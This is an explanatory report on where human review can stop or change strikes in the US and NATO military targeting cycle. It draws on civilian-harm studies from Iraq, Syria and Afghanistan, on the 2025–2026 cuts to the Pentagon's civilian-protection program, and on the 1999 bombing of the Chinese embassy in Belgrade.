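# Where human judgment changes outcomes in the military targeting cycle

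## What is the targeting cycle, and who can stop a strike?

Armed forces choose and attack targets in a repeated sequence called the targeting cycle. They set objectives, choose targets, decide how to attack them, approve and strike them, and assess the results. Analysts, planners, lawyers, commanders and aircrews all handle a target during the cycle, and some of them can reject it, delay it or call off the attack. A checkpoint is a step at which a named person or office has that power. Checkpoints exist partly to stop mistakes, and how well they do so matters more now that armed forces are handing parts of the cycle to software.

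Most public information about these steps comes from the United States, with a smaller number of Israeli, Dutch and NATO records. The fullest description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine that the most senior US officers issue for attacks involving more than one military service. It appears to be the newest edition openly available. A later one may well exist, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), a chart of all such publications, shows that only holders of a military identity card can open the current ones online. The basic structure has lasted. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (August 2026) still has lessons on the same six phases and the same drill for fleeting targets. Doctrine describes how the work should go, and commanders may depart from it when they judge the circumstances exceptional.

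### One warehouse, six phases

Suppose an enemy army is firing rockets from mobile launchers, which may be reloading at a metal-roofed warehouse beside a river port. This example is invented, but it follows the steps in US targeting doctrine. Staffs can run some steps at the same time or return to earlier ones.

In phase 1 (commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent), no analyst has found the warehouse yet. The joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in the operation, decides that rocket fire must fall sharply within two weeks and ranks rocket supply above other kinds of target. The commander also sets the criteria for identifying targets and names the people who may approve them on the commander's behalf. These decisions must follow the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how forces may fight. A decision this early can be the most powerful one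 in the cycle. For example, if the commander puts the port district off limits, forces may not strike the warehouse even if analysts later find it.

Phase 2 is target development and prioritization. Target development means building an electronic folder on what a target is, where it is and why it may be attacked. Analysts start with the whole system and work down to individual buildings. A rocket force needs launchers, resupply trucks, command posts and storage. An analyst notices trucks of the right type outside the warehouse in satellite photographs, nominates the building as a possible target and opens a folder on it. The folder then goes through basic, intermediate and advanced stages, each of which requires a minimum set of data. Analysts ask how much the rocket force would lose if the building were destroyed, how quickly it could replace the loss, and how hard the building is to damage.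 They also have to check the no-strike list, a database of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack without special authority.

Several organizations may contribute to one file. The joint force remains responsible for the quality of target intelligence even when it asks others to produce it, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an earlier edition of the rules for this work. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) pointed out the manual's warning, printed in bold, that a lack of diligence in this work can in extreme cases do strategic harm to the United States and its allies.

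Two reviews come next. In target vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the information behind a target is accurate, in this case whether the warehouse really contains rockets. In target validation, a validation board or similar body checks whether striking the target would still serve the objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement.

The two reviews carry different powers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made vetting optional, and a commander asks for it when a target seems at high risk of mischaracterization or may serve both military and civilian purposes. They reasoned that vetting every target would exhaust the agencies and leave too few analysts for the riskiest ones. The agencies' answers tell the commander how uncertain the case is, but they "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target." Validation can keep a target off the list, but it starts from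 the description in the target's file. A warehouse full of rice could pass validation if it was convincingly described there as a rocket store. A commander would also have little reason to ask for vetting in such a case, because nothing in the file would suggest that the building had been misidentified.

Once validated, the warehouse goes on either the joint target list or the restricted target list. The restricted list is for lawful targets with conditions attached, such as a ban on a particular weapon. A component, such as the air force contingent, then nominates the warehouse for attack in a given period, and it goes on a draft list ranked by priority.

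In phase 3, capabilities analysis, planners work out which parts of the warehouse matter, pair those parts with suitable weapons, discard the pairings that aren't feasible and estimate the effects of the rest. This includes a collateral damage estimate, which uses a set method to forecast the harm a strike would do to civilians and civilian objects. For example, a large bomb might damage the houses behind the warehouse when a smaller one would not. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not treat the estimate as the sole basis for a decision. But if the expected harm exceeds the limit set for the theater, the target goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

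In phase 4, "commander's decision and force assignment", the commander approves, rejects or amends the draft priority list, on which the warehouse is one entry. Planners have already condensed the warehouse's folder into a short brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan. A coordination board of senior staff may review the list first, but under the doctrine it should avoid getting too involved in tactical decisions. Intelligence agencies should have a chance to raise their concerns again at this point, especially if much time has passed since validation. After approval, planners assign aircraft and weapons and issue the orders.

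Phase 5 is mission planning and force execution. A squadron receives the order, studies the target material and plans the flight. By now the photographs may be weeks old, so staff are supposed to recheck whether the target still matters and its location is right. Those carrying out the attack also need positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object or person they are about to strike is a lawful military target. This can come from visual recognition, electronic signals or other sensors. If live video an hour before the attack shows families queuing at the loading bay, the air component's commander can normally change the day's plan, within the joint force commander's guidance.

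In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment, a review of what the strike hit and with what effect. They also look at how the weapons performed, what harm civilians suffered and whether a second attack is needed. Stored rockets should explode in a fire, so if the warehouse burned without explosions, a careful analyst would want to know what was inside. The answer would come too late to save that warehouse, but it could still prevent a strike on the one next door.

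### Where NATO differs

NATO's members use a very similar cycle, differing mainly in who reviews what. The 2021 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* removed references to vetting on the ground that it is a national responsibility. It also dropped the term "red card holder", the name for an officer who can refuse a country's part in a coalition strike. The doctrine still includes national approvals, so dropping the term does not necessarily mean that countries gave up that power. NATO's version of the drill for fleeting targets adds a step, "exploit", between engaging and assessing.

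The United States recorded several objections. It would not accept a review by a gender adviser before validation, and said it relies on intelligence, operations and legal staff for this. It also rejected NATO's wording on protected places that an enemy has taken over. Under that wording, a hospital with a command post inside remains a no-strike site until it stops working as a hospital. The United States held that military use ends the building's protected status even if patients remain. US and NATO staff could therefore categorize the same building differently.

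### When the target will not wait

The warehouse went through deliberate targeting, which means attacking targets prepared and approved in advance, over days to years. Dynamic targeting means attacking targets found or changed too late for the planned process, over minutes to hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff associate it with the current execution period, usually 24 hours. The same object can be either kind of target, depending on timing. Some attacks combine the two approaches, as when planners prepare an "on-call" target in advance and forces attack it when it turns up.

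Suppose that two days before the warehouse strike, a drone crew sees a covered truck leave the loading bay. The targeting process now shortens to six steps, which US forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, the crew and the analysts behind them detect something that may be a target and decide what to do about it. They can pursue the truck, pass it to the deliberate process, keep looking, discard it or put it on the no-strike list. To fix it, they point more sensors at it, establish exactly where and what it is, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. This step is supposed to produce positive identification. Then they track it. If the truck drives into a covered market and three similar trucks drive out, the staff have probably lost it and must fix it again or even go back to finding it.

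Most of the decisions happen in the "target" step. Staff validate the truck as a target, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage and clear the airspace. They then present an option to the engagement authority, the commander authorized to approve a given strike. If the commander approves, the order goes to an aircraft, whose crew must receive and understand it, and identification continues through the attack. The first assessment follows immediately, but it usually contains too little information to support a recommendation to attack again, although a confirmed miss can be an exception.

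The truck is supposed to get the same standard of diligence as the warehouse, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that it gets less detail in practice. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. The instructions for validating such a target refer to "vetted entities", but an outside agency is unlikely to have vetted a truck that appeared twenty minutes ago. The people who found the truck may also be the ones who judge what it is. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can sometimes carry out every step itself, with a much shorter approval process.

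Some of the judgment happens earlier. For time-sensitive targets, which are so dangerous, or so valuable and fleeting, that the commander wants them attacked at once, the doctrine recommends coordinating and deciding as much as possible beforehand. The commander sets out how much risk is acceptable, including risk to civilians, and gives authority to whichever control center has the best information. A decision made in four minutes may therefore rest on guidance that took weeks to prepare. That guidance can define which trucks are worth attacking, but someone still has to judge whether a particular truck is one of them.

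### Who decides and who advises

The table lists the checkpoints and the advisory reviews that inform them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set few deadlines, so the times are approximate and mostly based on whether a step belongs to planned or urgent work.

| Step | Who | Question | What they see | Usual time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting guidance | Joint force commander | Which kinds of target may forces attack, and on what conditions? | Plans, national orders, rules of engagement | Days to months ahead | Can rule out whole classes of target |
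| File quality control | Command building the file | Does the file meet the standard? | The target folder | Days to months | Can hold a target back |
| No-strike check | Targeting staff, using a list that intelligence staff maintain | Is this a protected place? | Database of known protected places | Minutes, if the list is current | Blocks a strike until someone with authority removes the entry |
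| Vetting (optional) | Intelligence agencies | Is the target what the file says it is? | The file and the agencies' own intelligence | Days or longer, with an expedited track | Advises |
| Validation | Joint force commander, or a board or delegate | Does a strike serve the objectives and comply with the law? | The file, the guidance, legal advice | Days if planned, minutes if urgent | Can stop it |
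| Legal review | Military lawyer on the commander's staff | Is the attack lawful? | The file, the weapon, the expected harm | Days if planned, minutes if urgent | Advises |
| Collateral damage estimate | Trained and certified staff | How much harm to civilians is likely? | Maps, images, weapon data | Hours if planned, minutes if urgent | Advises, but a high estimate sends the decision upward |
| Sensitive target review | Secretary of Defense or President | Is the strike worth its political or civilian cost? | A prepared case for the strike | Varies | Can stop it |
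| Priority list approval | Joint force commander or delegate | Is this the right set of targets for the period? | The list and a summary of the plan | Usually a daily cycle | Can reject or amend |
| Change on the day | Component commander | Does the plan still make sense? | New intelligence, current operations | Minutes to hours | Can stop or change it |
| Dynamic strike approval | Engagement authority | Should forces strike this target now? | Sensor feeds, staff summaries, estimate of harm | Minutes to hours | Can stop it |
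| Identification during the attack | Crew or on-scene commander | Is this the right target, and is it still lawful? | Live video, other sensors, radio | Seconds to minutes | Can hold fire or break off |
| Battle damage assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | What did the strike hit? | Later images and reports | Minutes to months | Too late for this strike; can advise against another |

Very few of the people in the table can find out whether the warehouse holds rockets. Vetting is meant to check this directly, but it is optional and advisory. The crew can hold fire, but from above they see only a roof and a loading bay, so they can confirm that it is the building in the folder but not that the folder is right about what's inside.

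### The duty to verify and to cancel

Checking a target is a legal duty. The main treaty rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives, not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimize it. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

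The duty continues after approval. Under the same article, forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The treaty places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide on an attack, but the clause on cancelling doesn't say who must act, and lawyers usually read it as covering the crew as well. On that reading, a pilot who sees a red crescent on the warehouse roof must cancel or suspend the attack even if a general has approved it.

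Although the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, its doctrine contains a similar duty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is no longer a lawful military objective, and they note that target intelligence may prove faulty after an attack has begun.

Both duties leave room for argument. What is "feasible" depends on the time and equipment available, so a staff with ten minutes has to check less than one with ten days. The duty to cancel depends on something becoming "apparent", which is unlikely if people have stopped looking. In cases of real doubt, NATO presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action, which would protect the warehouse. The United States entered a reservation in 2021, arguing that such a presumption could demand more certainty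 than combat allows. The Pentagon moved closer to the NATO position in 2023, when it revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective.

### When a person's judgment changes the outcome

Human judgment constrains an outcome when a person's review changes a strike or prevents it. A signature shows that someone was present at a step, but to know whether their judgment had any effect, one has to ask what would have happened without their review.

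In the warehouse example, suppose a board member reads the folder, finds nothing wrong and sends it on. The bomb falls just as it would have without the board. Now suppose an analyst vetting the target points out that the photographs are eight months old. The commander orders new ones, they show a food distributor, and the warehouse comes off the list. The analyst has no power to stop the strike, but prevents it by raising a problem that the commander acts on. Or suppose a planner picks the smaller bomb. The warehouse is still destroyed, but the houses behind it survive because of the planner's judgment.

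A catch is a case in which a checkpoint stopped or changed a strike that would have been a mistake. Not every change of outcome is a catch. A commander who decides not to strike the warehouse because bombs are short changes the outcome without correcting an error. Judgment can also wrongly prevent a strike or wrongly cause one. An officer who hesitates over a real rocket store leaves the enemy with rockets to fire, and an observer who mistakes sacks of rice for ammunition can cause a strike that nobody had planned.

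## At which stage do fatal errors enter, and how do we know?

Errors caught before a strike rarely become public, so most of what outsiders know about mistakes in the targeting cycle comes from strikes that killed civilians. Researchers have sorted many of these cases by cause, and their evidence suggests that the deadliest errors are mostly made while staff are still working out what a target is and who is near it. But much of that evidence comes from armed forces' reviews of their own strikes, and those reviews missed a great deal.

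### Five kinds of mistake over Iraq and Syria

The most detailed public collection covers the American-led air campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The investigative reporter Azmat Khan sued the Pentagon and obtained more than 1,300 of its assessments of claims that airstrikes had harmed civilians between September 2014 and January 2018. In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) looked for patterns in the roughly 200 cases that the military accepted as "credible", meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. They also drew on Khan's earlier work for the New York Times, which compared the files with reporting at the sites of 60 accepted cases and about three dozen others.

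They describe five kinds of mistake. In a misidentification, the military mistakes civilians or a civilian building for a military target. In other cases the target is real, but the military doesn't know that civilians are there. A secondary explosion happens when a bomb sets off munitions or fuel at the target, and the blast can reach much farther than planners expected. Sometimes a person walks or drives into view after the weapon has left the aircraft. Other decisions rest on a doubtful judgment that the expected harm is proportionate to the military gain.

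| Kind of mistake | In the cases the military accepted | At the sites the New York Times visited | Where the error usually enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of deaths and injuries | Phase 2 (target development), or the "find" to "target" steps of an urgent strike |
| Undetected civilians | About a fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three quarters of deaths and injuries | Phases 2 and 3 (capabilities analysis), or phase 5 (execution) if the scene has changed |
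| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of deaths and injuries | Half of deaths and injuries | Phase 3, when planners choose weapons and estimate harm |
| Civilians arriving after release | More than half of cases, 10% of deaths and injuries | No figure | Phase 5 |
| Doubtful proportionality | At least a quarter of deaths and injuries | No figure | Phases 3 and 4 (commander's decision) |

The last column matches Hathaway and Khan's categories to the phases of US doctrine. The percentages don't add up to 100, partly because one strike can go wrong in several ways. In March 2017, for example, US forces bombed two ISIS snipers on a roof in the al-Jadida district of Mosul without knowing that families were sheltering downstairs or that the building held explosives, and 105 civilians died.

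Reporters' site visits produce a different ranking of errors from the military's files. In the files, the most common mistake involved civilians who arrived late, such as a man pushing a cart past an ISIS mortar. These cases usually killed few people, and the usual checkpoints can do little to prevent them because everyone has already approved the strike. At the sites reporters visited, most of the harm came from failures to detect civilians and from secondary explosions. Those are failures of target development and capabilities analysis, which staff often had days or months to notice. Khan doesn't seem to have picked the sites at random, though, and if she went mostly to the deadlier ones, that would explain part of the difference.

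Four strikes around Tabqa, in Syria, show how errors in a target's file can go uncaught at every later step. Planners had chosen the targets long before, but waited until allied ground forces were pushing into the town. Officials approved all four in a final review on March 16, 2017, and aircraft struck two days later. The case for one ISIS "headquarters" rested on a single report, almost six months old, that a senior ISIS official had frequented the building. The file included a warning that there was no surveillance video of it. Officials had still taken the building off a no-strike list because, on little evidence, they considered it used only by ISIS. The intelligence on a supposed weapons factory was 10 and 28 months old, and included the fact that the building had once been a bakery. The first damage assessments reported that every strike had gone as planned. The military reread the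 files only after outsiders alleged civilian deaths, and it then concluded that ten civilians had died at two of the four targets.

Errors of proportionality are harder to trace to one phase, because they can begin in one and cause harm in another. Shortly before a strike in early 2017, planners spotted three children on the roof of a house where they believed ISIS fighters slept, and sent the target back for more work. The next day it returned with the children added to the casualty estimate, but the house was now listed as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that could justify the strike without approval from higher up. The Times later found that 12 civilians had died there, and found no evidence of an ISIS target at the point of impact.

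### Why Afghan cases look different

Analysts at CNA, a research organization that works for the US military, reached a very different figure for misidentification. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) combines CNA's studies of Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. It gives the total as "about 2,000" incidents in one passage and "several thousand" in another. About half of the cases they examined in Afghanistan were misidentifications. US and allied forces had assumed that civilians who died had been standing near a genuine target. They based the precautions they introduced between 2006 and 2008 on that assumption, and the number of incidents kept rising.

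Lewis and Ilachinski distinguish two kinds of misidentification. In a misperception, someone reads hostile intent into a civilian's appearance or behavior, as analysts did before a drone strike in Kabul in 2021. This usually happens in the "find" and "fix" steps. In a misassociation, the original intelligence is correct, but someone attaches it to the wrong person, vehicle or place. A drone crew may follow the right truck into traffic and then mistake another truck for it, or a unit may pick out the wrong house after receiving a location from another unit. These errors enter during tracking and handover, after a target may already have passed its checks.

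They also separate civilian deaths that commanders expected and accepted from those nobody foresaw. Most of the harm they studied was unforeseen. This matters for phase 4 because a commander can weigh civilian deaths against military advantage only if the estimate includes them. If the file gives zero expected deaths, a careful commander and a careless one will probably make the same decision.

Misidentification accounts for half of the cases in one war and 4 percent in another partly because the fighting differed. Afghan insurgents wore no uniforms, and some of the Afghan cases came from checkpoints where soldiers had seconds to judge an approaching car. The method of review probably explains part of the gap too. CNA's analysts combined military records with information from outside groups. A crew that mistakes civilians for fighters will see what look like dead fighters on its video, so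 unless someone on the ground contradicts the crew, the strike is recorded as a success and never counted as an error. A passer-by who appears after the weapon is released is much easier to record as a mistake, because the crew already recognizes that person as a civilian.

RAND, another research organization, studied the 2017 battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa. According to Military Times (2022), the study found that most civilian casualties came from conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence, and that the Pentagon had followed its own policies. Poor intelligence is a phase 2 problem, so the finding fits those from the site visits, but it is too broad to show which check should have caught which error.

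### Planned and urgent strikes

No armed force appears to have published error rates that would show whether deliberate strikes go wrong less often than dynamic ones. The obvious measure is the one CNA used in Afghanistan, the number of strikes that harmed civilians divided by the total number of strikes. A comparison needs both numbers for each kind of targeting, but the public files on Iraq and Syria start from complaints about particular strikes, so they leave out strikes that drew no complaint.

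Lewis and Ilachinski compare planned and urgent strikes qualitatively. The collateral damage estimate for a planned strike describes the scene at one moment, and civilians may move in during the days or weeks before the attack. Lewis and Ilachinski know of no standard tool for checking whether the scene has changed. In an urgent strike, staff can miss civilians because they have to complete the process so quickly. Some strikes in Afghanistan began as self-defense and continued after the danger had passed, without the approval required for an offensive attack.

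Planning doesn't rule out the worst results. The Tabqa strikes were deliberate, and so was a 2015 night attack on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. Planners forecast no civilian deaths at Hawija, but by the military's own account, as many as 70 civilians died. The al-Jadida strike, by contrast, was carried out urgently to support troops under fire.

Even with totals for both kinds of strike, a comparison would probably understate the harm from urgent ones. In a RAND study requested by Congress, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) found that planned strikes left far better records. Reviewers could consult the intelligence file, the choice of weapon and the damage estimate. For strikes in self-defense, the team reviewing casualties in Iraq and Syria often struggled to find even the video. If reviewers reject claims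 they can't check, dynamic targeting will look safer than it is.

### What post-strike reviews miss

Battle damage assessment exists mainly to show whether an attack worked against the enemy. Analysts look at the crater and the target, and then the surveillance aircraft move on to the next job. Until 2019, US commanders did not have to check for unintended damage after a strike. Hathaway and Khan found that, as a rule, nobody was assigned to look for civilian harm unless someone alleged it.

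Reviewers relied mostly on strike video, which often lasted only seconds or minutes. An overhead camera can't see people under a collapsed roof, and survivors and rescuers often stay out of sight at first for fear of a second strike. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of 21 cases in Afghanistan in 2010 in which investigators on the ground found civilian casualties. Video assessments had missed them in 19. Because all 21 cases involved civilian casualties, the figure doesn't measure how often strikes harm civilians, but it does show that video with no visible civilian casualties is weak evidence that there were none.

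An internal Pentagon review in 2018 examined 191 accepted incidents in Iraq and Syria. According to McNerney and colleagues, military sources had helped to identify all but 23 of them. Yet outside reports accounted for 58 percent of all the casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. The military was good at noticing one or two people hit in the open or in a car, but much worse at noticing a family inside a building. This probably helps to explain why late arrivals make up so much of the Pentagon's list of causes.

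A wrong assessment can also lead to another strike. In November 2016 a special operations team north of Raqqa saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for explosive ingredients. The team hit a truck that had just left the compound and thought it saw secondary explosions. That seemed to confirm its theory, so it got approval to strike three buildings in the compound. Analysts later found that there had been no secondary explosions and that the site was probably a cotton gin. The military accepted that two civilians had died but didn't recommend a full investigation, saying there was nothing new to learn.

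When a claim did arrive, the military was supposed to accept it if harm was more likely than not. In practice, McNerney and colleagues found, reviewers often wanted positive proof from the military's own sources, especially after strikes on buildings. They treated a video without visible casualties as evidence that there had been none. After a strike on a school near Raqqa in March 2017, the military rejected the first reports of civilian deaths. It reversed its decision after investigators from Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, interviewed local people and shared their findings. At Tabqa, reviewers rejected the claims about the former bakery based on two minutes of smoky video, and rejected the claims about a former fire station without any video of it.

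The military rejected many claims before anyone reviewed video. Hathaway and Khan calculated that more than half of the rejected allegations failed because the military could find no record of a strike in that area. The records were too unreliable to justify these rejections. Staff typed some strike logs by hand, and one officer warned in an assessment that the log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes." The military dismissed a claim about a strike in Mosul on February 19, 2017, because it had no strikes listed for that neighborhood. After a later claim about the same attack, it accepted ten deaths, but the Times documented 20 in and around the first building alone.

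Site visits could have settled many of these disputes. In more than 1,300 assessments, Hathaway and Khan found one in which officials visited the site, at al-Jadida, and one more in which they interviewed survivors or witnesses. Often the unit that carried out a strike also investigated it, as happened at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019. Fewer than 12 percent of the accepted cases led to a full investigation. At the sites it visited, the Times counted nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged.

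This was partly understandable, because the United States had few troops on the ground and nobody could safely send investigators into neighborhoods that ISIS still held. But the military also made little use of people who could get information from those neighborhoods, and it often left cases closed when they sent more of it.

Independent groups' counts have weaknesses too, because the groups can't see the military's strike records and some rely heavily on local news and social media. But the gaps between their counts and the military's are too large for these weaknesses alone to explain. For Syria in 2019, the Pentagon reported 21 civilian deaths, while Airwars, a British monitoring group, reported between 490 and 1,118. Tritten (2022), in *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*, quoted McNerney as calling Airwars' procedures "very rigorous"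 and the military's "flawed by comparison".

All of these reviews begin with a strike that hurt someone, and better video would not remove that limit. If an analyst notices that a warehouse stores rice and the commander drops it from the list, there is no strike to investigate, so nobody opens a file. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a few moments when soldiers held their fire and avoided killing civilians, but they offer anecdotes rather than a count. The casualty files can therefore show that a mistake got past validation, but not whether validation stops nine mistakes in ten or one in ten. An early phase may also look worse than it is because every target passes through it. And a mistake at the start can get past several later checks, so the phase where it entered may not be the best place to catch it.

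### The program that was meant to keep the record

Even an imperfect record can save lives if someone studies it during the war. In 2009, CNA's analysts began looking for patterns in the Afghan cases, and commanders changed their rules on airstrikes and checkpoints in response. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. In January 2011, the analysts noticed that the rate of civilian harm was rising for several types of operation and warned headquarters. Headquarters made changes, and the rates fell again. CNA was judging the effect of its own advice, and other things were changing in Afghanistan at the same time. But harm per operation also fell where the analysts could measure it, so fewer operations can't be the whole explanation.

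The Pentagon did not build on this for long. By the early 2020s its records were "a hot mess", McNerney told Army Times (2022), with spreadsheets scattered over shared drives and no central system. Khan's reporting and the Kabul strike put pressure on Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, who released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to spread lessons, posted specialists to the regional commands and began building a shared data platform. At the program's height, about 200 people worked on it and McNerney directed the center.

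The best public account of what became of the program comes from the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG 2026). It found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. The data platform was on course to open that October. The program already had problems. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions. Some critics objected to the whole idea, arguing that the law of war and the targeting rules already protect civilians and that more oversight would make commanders hesitate.

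In February 2025, under the new administration, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to the program. Soon afterward, officials told staff that both the policy office and the center would close, Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center, according to Army Times (2026). Congress has not agreed to close the center, so it still exists, though largely on paper.

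Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a formal decision by April 2026, but the department had acted as if he had. DoD OIG found that the department had stopped paying for the data platform, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. It had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. DoD OIG warned that the department might no longer be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. DoD OIG asked for a plan to fix this, but the policy chief did not agree that one was needed.

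In ProPublica's *The US Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026), former staff estimated that around 90 percent of the program had been lost. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had cut its team from ten people to one and refilled only a handful of posts for the war with Iran. The war began in February 2026 with attacks that included a strike on a school in Minab. In May, the commander overseeing the war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the abandoned database could have helped corroborate them.

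The Pentagon still publishes some figures, acknowledging that it killed 153 civilians in 2025, but that total excludes its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also built an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Faster processing would help with a backlog, but software that uses the same strike logs and videos will have the same gaps.

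In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the reaction to civilian deaths might lead to the program's partial restoration. But in September, the United States sent no delegation when an international group on civilian harm that it had helped found met at NATO headquarters, according to Allam and Rose (2026) in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

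## What happens when the target file is wrong?

An error in a target's file can get past every later check, as it did in two American strikes. In May 1999, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. In February 2026, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, which planners had mistaken for part of a naval base. Both were deliberate strikes on buildings, and staff had weeks to notice the mistake in the first case and years in the second.

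The public evidence is much better for the Belgrade bombing than for the Minab strike. Senior officials explained the Belgrade bombing on the record within three months. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have released its Minab investigation, so most of what outsiders know about the decisions behind that strike comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

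In March 1999, CIA officers began considering the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement as a target for NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. The directorate helped supply the Yugoslav military, which made it a legitimate target. The officers knew its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but satellite-guided bombs need coordinates.

*Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), the explanation that a senior US diplomat gave the Chinese government, describes how an intelligence officer in Washington tried to locate the directorate from its street address. The officer consulted three maps, none of which marked the directorate. The maps did show three buildings with known addresses about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti, including the Hyatt hotel. The officer drew parallel lines from those buildings to the boulevard and assumed that the house numbers at both ends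 of each line would match.

In a simple version of this reasoning, number 10 on one street should stand level with number 10 on the next. That works only if both streets start numbering from the same end, count at the same rate and put the odd numbers on the same side. Several of these assumptions were wrong in New Belgrade. The lines led to the Chinese embassy, about 300 meters from the real headquarters.

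The US military teaches this technique for finding a rough position in the field. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), the CIA's director told Congress that it should not be used to aim bombs. The CIA reviewed the proposed target at three meetings, but nobody discussed how the officer had found the building. The CIA did not normally put together whole target packages by itself and had no written procedures for doing so. The package it sent to the military contained no warning that the location was approximate.

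The no-strike database, then called the "no-hit list", should have been the next safeguard. Staff checked the coordinates against several databases and found nothing protected there. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still gave its old address, about four miles away. Tenet explained that the agencies built their databases to catalog targets and gave little attention to places they did not want to hit. Updating the records was unglamorous work that managers often cut first when money was short.

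Having several databases didn't help because they weren't independent. According to Pickering, the Chinese embassy's old address had gone into both the target database and the no-hit list, so comparing the two could not expose the error. The right address was in the phone book, American diplomats had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report had given its location. But the people reviewing the file thought they were looking at a Yugoslav supply agency, so they had no reason to ask where the Chinese embassy was.

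The file then went to the US European Command, where reviewers compared its coordinates with the ones a mapping analyst had entered in the database. Tenet called this process circular. Staff also studied satellite images for risks to civilians. They saw no flags or seals on the building and reported no concerns about its surroundings. A collateral damage check covers what is near a target, but here the protected building was the target itself.

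Deputy Defense Secretary Hamre (1999) testified in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that other intelligence agencies were supposed to evaluate any target developed in Washington. By mistake, nobody outside the Defense Department examined this one after the European Command submitted it for approval. Senior officers asked whether the directorate was a lawful and useful target and how to limit the damage, but they did not ask whether it was in that building, because approvers normally assumed the location was correct. According to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*, the folder described the target as a warehouse, and President Clinton approved the strike with that description.

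One CIA officer who didn't work on targeting did have doubts. He heard about the proposal by chance and remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away. On Tuesday, May 4, he phoned an officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support his suspicion, but he did not yet know that the building was on the target list, and he left for a training course without passing the information on.

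He learned this when he returned on the afternoon of Friday, May 7, with the bombing due that night. He couldn't reach the officer he had spoken to before, and by the time he reached another officer in Naples, the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters. The people in Europe later said they thought he meant it was another of the directorate's buildings, and so still a legitimate target. Nobody took the problem to a senior officer who could have stopped the strike.

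This officer had the right information, but he had no checkpoint of his own and no established way to reach someone who did. At the hearing where Tenet testified, Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, argued that even if the officer had stopped the bombing, it would not have shown that the system worked, because the officer had become involved almost by accident.

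Around midnight in Belgrade, a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs. They hit the building they were aimed at, which was the Chinese embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 embassy staff. The crew were flying too high and too fast to see a flag at night.

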